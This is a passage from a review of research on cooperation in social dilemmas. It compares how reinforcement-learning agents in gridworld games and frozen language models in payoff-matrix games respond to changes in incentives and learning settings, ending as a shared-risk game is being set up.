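
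### Changing the learner and keeping the game

For their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues left the games alone and changed three settings of the agents.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to the future (a higher discount factor) defected more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section, patience instead makes cooperation possible, because the punishment for defecting comes later. In Gathering, an attacker gives up apples at first and benefits later, so a patient agent has more reason to attack. In the invented example, a player with a discount factor of 0.99 values the apples it gives up during ten steps of hunting at 0.96 and the extra apples from 25 steps alone at 2.01, so it attacks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.65 and 0.32, and it does not attack. Where apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack.

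Leibo and colleagues trained agents on constantly refreshed batches of either 100,000 or one million recorded moves, and agents with the larger batch defected less in both games. They attribute this to the larger batch containing more examples of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, these examples help an agent dodge the beam more than they help it aim, and in Wolfpack they help the two agents coordinate.

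The third setting was network size. A larger network raised defection in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming, and lowered it in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of these skills explains the results, but they report no experiment that made aiming easier while keeping the payoffs the same.

The network result matters because Gathering and Wolfpack both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so someone who knew only the payoff tables would expect any change in the agents to affect both games the same way. For a language model in a text game, attacking is often just one of the words it may answer with, which makes it no harder than cooperating. An effect that depends on a difference in difficulty between the two should then disappear.

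### Twelve agents on a commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), larger groups of agents harvest apples that can run out. A picked apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 10% per step if there are more than four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Everyone does better if agents leave some apples, but other agents may take the apples that one agent leaves.

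A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents learning together on a larger map went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and picking up whatever they met. They found no use for the beam, which removes a player for 25 steps, and soon stopped firing. Apples stayed plentiful.
- **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become good at finding dense patches and harvesting them fast. In a typical episode at the worst point, the apples were gone after about 500 steps, and agents collected less than half as many as they had when they moved at random.
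- **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. Agents discovered that tagging a rival leaves more apples for them, at first only when apples were very scarce and later in times of greater plenty. Peace declined, yet the total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The harvest recovered because players in time-out do not eat apples, and constant fighting kept the number of active harvesters below what the map could support. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents harvested considerably less sustainably.

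The rules stayed the same from the first episode to the last, so learning produced the phases. Learners can get better at their own task while all of them end up with less reward. There is no reason to expect a frozen language model to go through the same phases. If its prompt describes how apples regrow, it can harvest sparingly, or strip the map, from the first step.

Other experiments in the paper changed the rules or the map. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It earned more than the others, who depleted most of the rest of the map. Walled regions with a single entrance are easier to defend, and incomes became more unequal on maps with such regions than on maps with more entrances or no walls. Learning also affected inequality, because the agent that first learned to keep others out took most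 of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on one map, but on another, where one region grew apples faster than the rest, the others never caught up.

Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams to compare agents that tag with agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes, agents got higher returns by tagging, however many others tagged, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. But the group's total return would have been highest with seven non-taggers. Earlier, after 500 episodes, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's returns. Late in training, once there were more than five non-taggers, each further switch raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered the non-taggers' returns.

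A Schelling diagram shows the returns of particular trained agents, and the returns of the same two choices changed as the agents became more skilled. This suggests that incentives depend on the players as well as the game, so applying such a diagram to a language model requires new measurements with language models playing.

### Envy and guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses five players and two games that later studies have often reused. Harvest is a version of the apple commons. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and each episode starts with too much waste for any apple to grow. Someone has to leave the field to clean the water, and everyone can then eat the apples, including players who never clean.

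The payoffs R, P, S and T are not enough to describe games with more than two players. Hughes and colleagues write R_c(ℓ) for the average return of the cooperators, and R_d(ℓ) for that of the defectors, when ℓ of the N players cooperate. In a sequential social dilemma, full cooperation gives a higher return than full defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and than being exploited by defectors, R_c(N) > R_c(0). There must also be fear or greed in the group sense of the first section. Fear means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when the number of cooperators i is small, and greed means that the same inequality holds when i is large. The two curves of the Schelling diagram are R_c(ℓ+1) and R_d(ℓ), the returns a player can get by cooperating or defecting when ℓ of the others cooperate.

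To draw the diagrams, the experimenters had to produce cooperators and defectors. In Harvest, they changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both games turned out to be social dilemmas, and in both, defection is better in the short run but causes damage later.

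Ordinary self-interested learners failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents experienced as reward, using a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike inequality:

felt reward = own reward − [α/(N − 1)] × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − [β/(N − 1)] × (sum of the amounts by which others are behind)

The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Because agents eat apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards fade. If it compared rewards at each moment instead, any agent that had just eaten an apple would briefly appear better off than the others.

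For example, in a group of five agents with running totals of 10, 6, 2, 2 and 2, the agent with 6 is behind only the leader, by 4. With α set to 5 and β to 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results, envy lowers that agent's reward by 5/4 × 4 = 5, and guilt lowers the leader's by 0.05/4 × (4 + 8 + 8 + 8) = 0.35. Agents can also give up 1 reward to fire a beam that fines another player 50. If the agent with 6 fines the leader, it gives up 1 and removes its whole envy penalty of 5.

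Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected a lot of apples. Envy did not help there, since fining a player does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because envious agents fined those who took too much. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group felt it.

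An obvious reading of Hughes and colleagues is that changing the payoffs led to cooperation, and some small side experiments support it. In one, an agent could press a button that sent its remaining apples to another player. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty ones did, even though pressing it could only lower the number of apples they ate.

Another experiment points towards learning as the explanation. The harm from stripping a patch arrives long after the act, so a learner has trouble connecting the two (the credit assignment problem). Envy and guilt produce a penalty almost immediately, during the overharvesting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the same extra reward, its benefit disappeared. The delay should have mattered much less if the agents were simply responding to a different total reward.

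The paper's theoretical argument also depends on what agents learn first. Guilt can sustain cooperation if several agents first learn to cooperate, as in Cleanup. Envy leads agents to punish defectors, so it works where agents first learn to defect, as in Harvest.

### How much results depend on the algorithm

These experiments used to need a great deal of computing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rewrote nine such games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, to run in parallel on graphics processors. They report training one of the simpler games for a billion steps in under three hours, against estimates of about 150 and 1,300 hours for two standard open-source setups. (*OpenSocialJax*, the gridworld test for language models described in the first section, belongs to the same line of work.)

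Guo, Shi and colleagues trained independent learners on each game while varying how much each agent benefits from the others' rewards. At a ratio of 0, an agent learns only from its own reward. At 0.5, a point earned by another player counts half as much as one the agent earns itself, and at 1 all rewards are shared equally. The table gives average returns for five of the games.

| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
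|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up (7 players) | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map (7 players) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coins (2 players) | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining (6 players) | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement (5 players) | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, a player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. In Coop Mining, players can dig iron alone or gold together. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when a player gives them away.

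Each row uses the same learning algorithm, so the very large differences within it come from the rewards. Selfish learners in Clean Up earned nothing. Some degree of sharing helped in every game, although a ratio of 0.25 changed almost nothing in the open version of Harvest.

In Clean Up, agents unexpectedly did best with half-sharing. If only incentives mattered, full sharing should do at least as well, since it makes every agent want what is best for the group. But full sharing also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward, and it lets an agent collect while others work. Guo, Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why half-sharing did better. The results are noisy (the standard deviation is 340 at 0.5 and 410 at 0.75), but the gap between 1,780 and 970 is wide. So a learning problem changes which incentive scheme works best.

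The suite also includes comparisons that mostly concern the learner. MAPPO, an algorithm that uses information from all agents during training to estimate future reward, performed strongly in Clean Up. In Gift Refinement and a version of Harvest where two players must defend a room together, it did worse than independent learners with a shared reward. The training curves were almost the same whether the agents shared one neural network or each had its own.

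Guo, Shi and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams too, with agents trained on shared rewards as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. Clean Up shows greed, because a free-rider does well once enough others clean, and apples grow only with at least three cleaners. Harvest shows fear, because an agent does better cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector on the open map severely reduces the others' returns. On the map with two separate rooms, this takes more than one defector. In Perolat and colleagues' commons, by contrast, tagging always gave higher returns, partly because the two papers compare different choices.

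In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that selfish learners also fail in a smaller, four-player Cleanup. They designed an agent that gives part of its reward to players whose actions help it. When they placed one such agent among three selfish learners, one of the three began to clean. The selfish learners' algorithm was unchanged, but the gifts had changed the reward for cleaning. This worked because the recipient was still learning and could discover that cleaning was now worthwhile. A frozen agent would have to notice the gifts in its history and infer the reason for them.

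*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and changed the learners' attitude to risk. Two agents on a 5-by-5 grid choose between a cooperation zone and a defection zone. The payoffs are R = 2, T = 3, S = 0.5 and P = 0, which makes the game a form of Chicken. Ordinary learners were very unstable because the game has two equally good equilibria in which one agent exploits the other. Risk-averse learners, which expect the other agent to be hostile, both cooperated. A cautious frozen agent that knew the payoffs could make the same choice without any training, because the worst payoff from cooperating is 0.5 and the worst from defecting is 0.

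### The number of players

None of these gridworld studies changed the number of players while keeping everything else fixed. Perolat and colleagues put one agent on a small map and twelve on a large one. Kong and colleagues tried eight agents in Cleanup, but on a larger map. Guo, Shi and colleagues ran games with 20 agents, but the agents only acted randomly, to measure computing speed.

Evidence on group size from outside gridworlds is mixed. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff to give another player a larger benefit. The average cooperation rate fell from 0.73 with 10 agents to 0.40 with 30 and 0.34 with 60, even though episodes were longer in the bigger groups so that each pair still met about five times. The paper suggests that information about reputations has further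 to travel through a bigger network, which would make the drop an effect of learning rather than of payoffs. But *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that populations of 5 to 30 learners, who could choose partners and punish, all reached cooperation at similar rates.

Testing the effect of group size requires deciding what to hold constant. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), a study of one-shot games, concludes that larger groups cooperate less if the cost and benefit of cooperation stay the same, but may cooperate more if the benefit grows with the group. In Harvest, adding players to a fixed map leaves fewer apples for each. Enlarging the map in proportion keeps apples per player constant but changes how often agents meet. A claim that larger groups overharvest therefore needs to specify whether the map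 grew with the group.

### Exploration and learning rates

Gridworld papers provide little evidence about the effects of exploration or learning rates. Leibo and colleagues varied three settings of the learner, but neither of these. Perolat and colleagues used the same schedule of random moves as Leibo and colleagues, ending at 10%. With twelve agents, slightly more than one on average then acts at random at each step. This might be enough to strip the last apple from a patch that others are sparing, but Perolat and colleagues report no test of it. For Clean Up, Guo, Shi and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0005 for independent learners and 0.001 for MAPPO, but many other settings also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

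*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied exploration during training while keeping payoffs fixed. Its agents shared one neural network and were placed on grids of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50. Stronger exploration made cooperation collapse, at about the same exploration level on all three grids. Cooperation was measured after training, with learning switched off, so the collapse reflects learned defection, not just random moves.

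Otherwise, claims that exploration or unequal learning speeds cause conflict are based mostly on matrix games like those in the previous section. The apple-gathering experiments are not evidence for these claims.

### Findings that are hard to place

The scarcity result is a product of learning, but the learner was the same in every condition, and attacks increased where attacking was worth more. The direction of the effect might carry over to a frozen agent, since any agent that can work out the value of an attack has more reason to attack when apples are scarce. The rate of attack doesn't carry over, because it varied with network size and stored experience even among these simple learners.

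The discount factor is both a preference and a training setting. As a preference, it changes the best response, as in the example where the same attack is worthwhile at 0.99 but not at 0.9. As a training setting, it also determines how far back a reward spreads through the value estimates, so it affects what an agent can learn in a given time. The experiments of Leibo and colleagues cannot separate these roles. Telling a frozen model in its prompt how much later rewards count would test the preference alone.

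Inequity aversion changes the reward the agent learns from but not the game's rules or apples, so by the definition in the first section it is a change in the agent. With enough envy or guilt, the game may no longer be a dilemma for that agent. The delay experiment shows that much of the benefit in Cleanup and Harvest came from giving the learner a reward signal soon after it acted. Instructing a language model to care about equality might change what it aims for, but there is no reason to expect the instruction to reproduce an effect that depends on when a reward arrives.

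The table sorts the results by whether they changed with the game, with the learner, or with both.

| Result | Kind | Evidence for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples and long time-outs increase attacks (Leibo and colleagues) | Incentive | The learner stayed the same; apple supply and time-out changed |
| A larger team reward increases joint hunting (Leibo and colleagues) | Incentive | The learner stayed the same; the reward changed |
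| A larger capture radius increases joint hunting (Leibo and colleagues) | Both | It changes who gets paid and how precisely the wolves must coordinate |
| A higher discount factor increases defection (Leibo and colleagues) | Both | The game stayed the same, but the value of delayed gains changed |
| More stored experience reduces defection (Leibo and colleagues) | Learning | Only the training data kept by the agent changed |
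| A larger network raises defection in Gathering and lowers it in Wolfpack (Leibo and colleagues) | Both | Only the learner changed, but the game set the direction |
| Groups go from plenty to collapse to recovery (Perolat and colleagues) | Learning | The rules were constant; only the amount of training changed |
| The ability to tag makes harvesting more sustainable (Perolat and colleagues) | Incentive | The same kind of learner did worse with tagging disabled |
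| Walls with one entrance increase inequality (Perolat and colleagues) | Both | The map changed, but the winner was the first agent to learn exclusion |
| Envy and guilt increase cooperation (Hughes and colleagues) | Both | Felt rewards changed, but delaying them removed the benefit |
| Sharing rewards raises returns (Guo, Shi and colleagues) | Incentive | The algorithm stayed the same; only the sharing ratio changed |
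| Half-sharing beats full sharing in Clean Up (Guo, Shi and colleagues) | Both | The rewards changed, but the suggested cause is difficulty in learning from a shared reward |
| Risk-averse learners cooperate in a form of Chicken (*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*) | Both | Payoffs stayed the same, but caution also changes the best choice |
| Stronger exploration makes cooperation collapse (*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | Learning | Payoffs were fixed and the effect was similar at three population sizes |
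| Larger groups behave differently in gridworlds | Not established | Studies changed the map along with the number of players, or did not measure cooperation |

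## Frozen language models in two-player games with changed payoffs

Two-player games with written payoffs offer the simplest test of whether frozen language models respond to incentives. The experimenter can change one number in the prompt and keep the model, rules and wording the same, so any lasting change in cooperation must come from that number. The change may still have little to do with incentives, because a model can react to how a number looks as well as to how it affects the value of each choice. Telling these apart requires predicting which way cooperation should move if the model is responding to incentives.

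That prediction is weak in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a strict payoff maximiser always defects, whether greed is 2 or 4. The size of greed or fear matters only to an agent that sometimes cooperates, for example because it chooses partly at random or puts some value on cooperating.

The signs of greed and fear give a stronger test because the sign of greed determines the best response to a cooperator and the sign of fear determines the best response to a defector.

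### Changing greed and fear

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Each prompt describes the payoffs in sentences, states the number of rounds (ten in most games) and lists all earlier moves. The options have neutral names such as J and F, which vary at random between trials, so a model can't recognise the cooperative option by its name.

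Four of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas and two are Stag Hunts. The last two columns of the table give the average advantage of defecting against a partner who cooperates 80% or 20% of the time.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Partner cooperates 80% | Partner cooperates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, canonical | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, medium | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
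| Prisoner's Dilemma, harsh | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, mild | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Stag Hunt, standard | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Stag Hunt, risky | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

The canonical, medium and harsh games differ only in T, so greed rises across them while fear stays at 1. The mild game has lower greed and higher fear, so it is mild only if the partner usually cooperates. Against a partner who mostly defects, it gives the strongest reason to defect of the four games. The two Stag Hunts instead differ in fear, which rises from 2 to 3, while greed stays at −1.

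The medium and harsh games also break the condition that steady cooperation must score higher than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players who take turns average 3 points a round when T is 6, the same as steady cooperators, and 3.5 when T is 7. Two models that took turns in the harsh game would score higher than full cooperators, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

These comparisons are close to right for testing greed and fear, since only the payoffs change. But Affonso reports no separate cooperation rate for each variant. The published rates pool ten games, including public goods games and a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, although one figure labels them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. The Stag Hunt score is how often the two players made the same choice, so two players who both play safe score as well as two who both cooperate. Affonso has released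 the full dataset, so anyone could make the missing comparisons without running new games.

The pooled rates mainly show how much models differ when the payoffs are the same. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The rate also changed between versions from the same developer, falling from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) for OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3) for Google's Flash models. A finding about how one model responds to payoffs may therefore not hold for its successor.

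Some of the variation comes from the opponents. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, while the other sixteen also played each other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose a move, its opponent had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus cooperated after 92.8% of cooperative moves and Haiku after 68.5%, and both cooperated after about 5% of defections. If Haiku had kept these response rates but faced Opus's mix of moves, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 37%, closing a little under half of the gap between them. This probably overstates the effect of the opponents, since a strategy like tit-for-tat cooperates more when the model does.

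The final round provides better evidence about incentives. The end of the game is known in advance, and a partner cannot punish a defection in the last round. Between rounds 9 and 10, cooperation fell from 54.1% to zero for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47.1% to 1.5% for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6, from 55.6% to 56.9%. The payoffs and the wording of the rules were the same in both rounds, so Gemini and GPT-4.1 were responding to the fact that no rounds remained. They could have worked out from the rules that a last-round defection goes unpunished, or learned it from the large literature on this game. In either case, their behaviour changed in the direction expected from the incentives, unlike that of Opus.

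The battery also includes two versions of Chicken, where greed is positive and fear is negative. Twenty of the 25 models chose the risky option, driving straight on, less than 9% of the time. Against a partner who swerves 91% of the time, driving on has a higher expected payoff in a single round unless the loss from crashing instead of swerving is more than ten times the gain from driving on when the partner swerves. Affonso doesn't list the payoffs for these games, so it isn't clear whether the models were passing up a gain. They may also have been avoiding retaliation in later rounds.

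### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

A different test changes the payoffs but keeps the incentives the same. For example, multiplying all four payoffs by ten also makes greed and fear ten times larger, but every best response stays the same, so a payoff maximiser should behave exactly as before.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, applied this test to five commercial models. The game is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. Players try to minimise their penalties, which are T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10. Greed is therefore 2 and fear is 4, measured in penalty points saved. They multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each model played against a copy of itself, and one line of the prompt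 told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. This gave 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
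| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

Noise alone can produce a gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates. To check whether noise explained the gaps they observed, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times. The shuffled labels rarely produced gaps as large as the real ones (p = 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005, the smallest possible value, for the other models).

The largest changes came at low scales, where the penalties are fractions or small numbers. Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Changes above the original scale followed no common pattern. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the five-model average had a range of only 0.154, smaller than the ranges of three individual models.

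An agent might reasonably respond to scale if it cared about something besides the penalties. Suppose it treats cooperating as worth a fixed 5 penalty points. It would cooperate at the original scale, where defecting saves it 2 or 4 points, but defect at ten times the scale, where defecting saves 20 or 40. Qwen became slightly less cooperative at higher scales, as this example predicts, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok became much more cooperative.

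Payoff scale also affects some reinforcement learners. For a learner that follows the Boltzmann rule, multiplying every payoff by ten is the same as dividing its exploration temperature by ten. The averaged learner described earlier cooperated 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would cooperate less than 0.01% of the time if its payoffs were ten times larger, and about 48% of the time if they were ten times smaller. Larger payoffs therefore reduce cooperation in these learners too. The behaviour of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok doesn't fit this pattern either.

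At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them they were selfish than when it told them they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish prompt at every scale. For Qwen, the gap was 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 at the others.

Han and colleagues do not establish a cause, but one possible explanation is that these models treat the penalties as rewards. If they do, the option the study counts as cooperation always earns a player more (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but the two players together earn the most when both choose the other option. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two options swapped. A selfish player who misread the game this way would appear to cooperate, and a cooperative player would appear to defect.

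The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this misreading more likely because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues confirmed that their software scored the options correctly, but note that this doesn't show whether the models understood the dilemma. If misreading explains the Qwen results, Qwen's cooperation rate reflects how it read the instructions more than how it responded to fear and greed.

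*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same payoffs at scales of 0.1, 1 and 10, in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear trend. These models date from 2024, so the individual results are mainly of historical interest. The study also suggests that Claude misread the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese and maximised its penalties. One passage of the paper ranks the penalties as if larger ones were better.

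Within each language, Han and colleagues kept both the wording and the incentives the same at every scale, so the changes in cooperation are responses to the numbers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the numbers' size from that of their written form, since 0.06 differs from 6 in both. In experiments that vary only greed, changing T from 5 to 7 also changes a digit in the prompt, so a small shift in cooperation would not be enough to show that a model responds to greed.

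### Reasoning before choosing

Developers train reasoning models to write out good intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared these models with ordinary ones in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. This gives R = 200, P = 100, S = 0 and T = 300, so greed and fear are both 100.

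In 100 trials each, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and the reasoning model o1 cooperated 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times, and its reasoning version 3 times. DeepSeek's V3 cooperated 3 times, and its reasoning model R1 never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without extended reasoning and 96 times with it.

Li and Shirado never changed the payoffs, so their experiment cannot show whether reasoning makes a model more sensitive to them. A model would defect here whether it calculated its best response or had learned that defection is the "rational" answer in this kind of game. The prompt also describes the options as giving and keeping, which might have influenced the models. Running the same prompts with Stag Hunt payoffs would help, because a model that follows the payoffs would then have a reason to cooperate if it predicted that its partner would.

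The reasoning models may also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways, since o1 isn't just GPT-4o with added reasoning. Li and Shirado partly addressed this by prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step in a four-player game, which kept the weights fixed. GPT-4o also cooperated less when prompted this way.

In Affonso's repeated games, reasoning had little effect on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one, at 36.6% against 31.0%. More reasoning need not lead to more defection in a repeated game, because the partner can retaliate, which makes defection less clearly the best choice.

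### Changing the rules of the game

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and a small Qwen model. Models given this goal can therefore defect even if they weren't designed to reason.

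The Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval* has R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3, which are Li and Shirado's payoffs divided by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's trials, but only about half the time in the *CoopEval* dilemmas other than the public goods game. The incentives in the two Prisoner's Dilemmas are the same, so they can't explain this difference. More likely causes are *CoopEval*'s instructions to maximise points and to reason before answering, which Li and Shirado's basic prompt didn't include.

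Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The table gives average payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, extended | New partners each round; players also see the histories of a partner's past partners | 0.227 |
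| Reputation, simple | New partners each round; players see a partner's recent actions | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them under published rules | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism except the simple form of reputation, for which they prove a slightly weaker result. Cooperation is therefore possible in theory under all of the mechanisms, but the models cooperated to very different degrees. As with the learners in the earlier sections, the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that the players reach it. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, average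 payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.021 without any mechanism.

Contracts change greed and fear directly. If a player who defects on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma must give the cooperator 2 points, T falls from 3 to 1 and S rises from 0 to 2, so greed and fear both go from 1 to −1. Cooperation then earns more points whatever the partner does. Such a transfer always lowers greed and fear by the same amount, so we cannot tell from these contracts which of the two the model is responding to.

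Contracts also add text about an agreement, which might encourage cooperation by itself. A test could keep the contract's wording but cut the payment to 0.1 points, which leaves greed and fear at 0.9. If a model still cooperated, it would probably be responding to the agreement rather than the payment.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70%, 80% and 90% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation under repetition hardly changed. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance is at least 50%, so all three values are above that threshold. The experiment would need a value below it, such as 30%, to test whether the models cooperate less when repetition can no longer sustain cooperation. Under reputation, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, even though a lower chance weakens the incentive to cooperate.

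Tewolde and colleagues also included a Stag Hunt as a check. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to play the better equilibrium, in which both players hunt the stag. Every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, which implies that Qwen had trouble too. The paper describes difficulties only for these three models, which suggests that the Claude and Gemini models usually cooperated, even though they defected almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is the best evidence in these five studies that some frozen models respond to greed, because their cooperation seems to return when greed becomes negative. The evidence is still limited, since the two games differ in more than one payoff and the models may have recognised them from their training data.

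### Separating fear from greed

None of the five studies varies greed and fear independently and reports cooperation for every combination. A small experiment could do this. With R fixed at 6 and P at 3, changing only T and S in the prompt would produce all four combinations of positive and negative greed and fear. The partner could be a program that cooperates at a fixed rate stated in the prompt.

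| T | S | Greed | Fear | Game | Best choice if the partner cooperates 80% of the time | Best choice if the partner cooperates 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Defect |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Chicken | Defect | Cooperate |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 | No dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The best choice against the mostly cooperative partner depends only on the sign of greed, and against the mostly defecting partner only on the sign of fear. A model that plays from habit would make the same choice in all eight cases. A model that defects by rote when it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma would get the first row right but might fail in the others.

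Repeating the experiment with different option names and every payoff multiplied by ten would show how much the model's responses depend on the wording or the particular numbers. If the pattern in the table persisted, the model would be responding to greed and fear.

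## Frozen language models sharing a resource or a risk

A player's return on a contribution to a shared pool depends on how much the others contribute, how many players share the proceeds and, if the pool is a natural resource, how fast it grows back. An experimenter can change any of these without changing the models. The shared-risk game of Huynh and colleagues is the cleanest test, because the risk is a single number in the prompt and the best choice reverses as that number rises.

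### A shared risk

Each of the six players starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into the pool in each of the ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a single draw destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

The fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everyone pays it, each player ends with 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk, for an average of 36 at a risk of 0.1 and 4 at a risk of 0.9. The two plans have the same average payoff at a risk of 0.5.

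If cooperating means paying the fair share and defecting means paying nothing, these plans give the four payoffs R, P, S and T. With five cooperators and one defector, the pool reaches 100, so the defector gets the same payoff as if nobody had paid.

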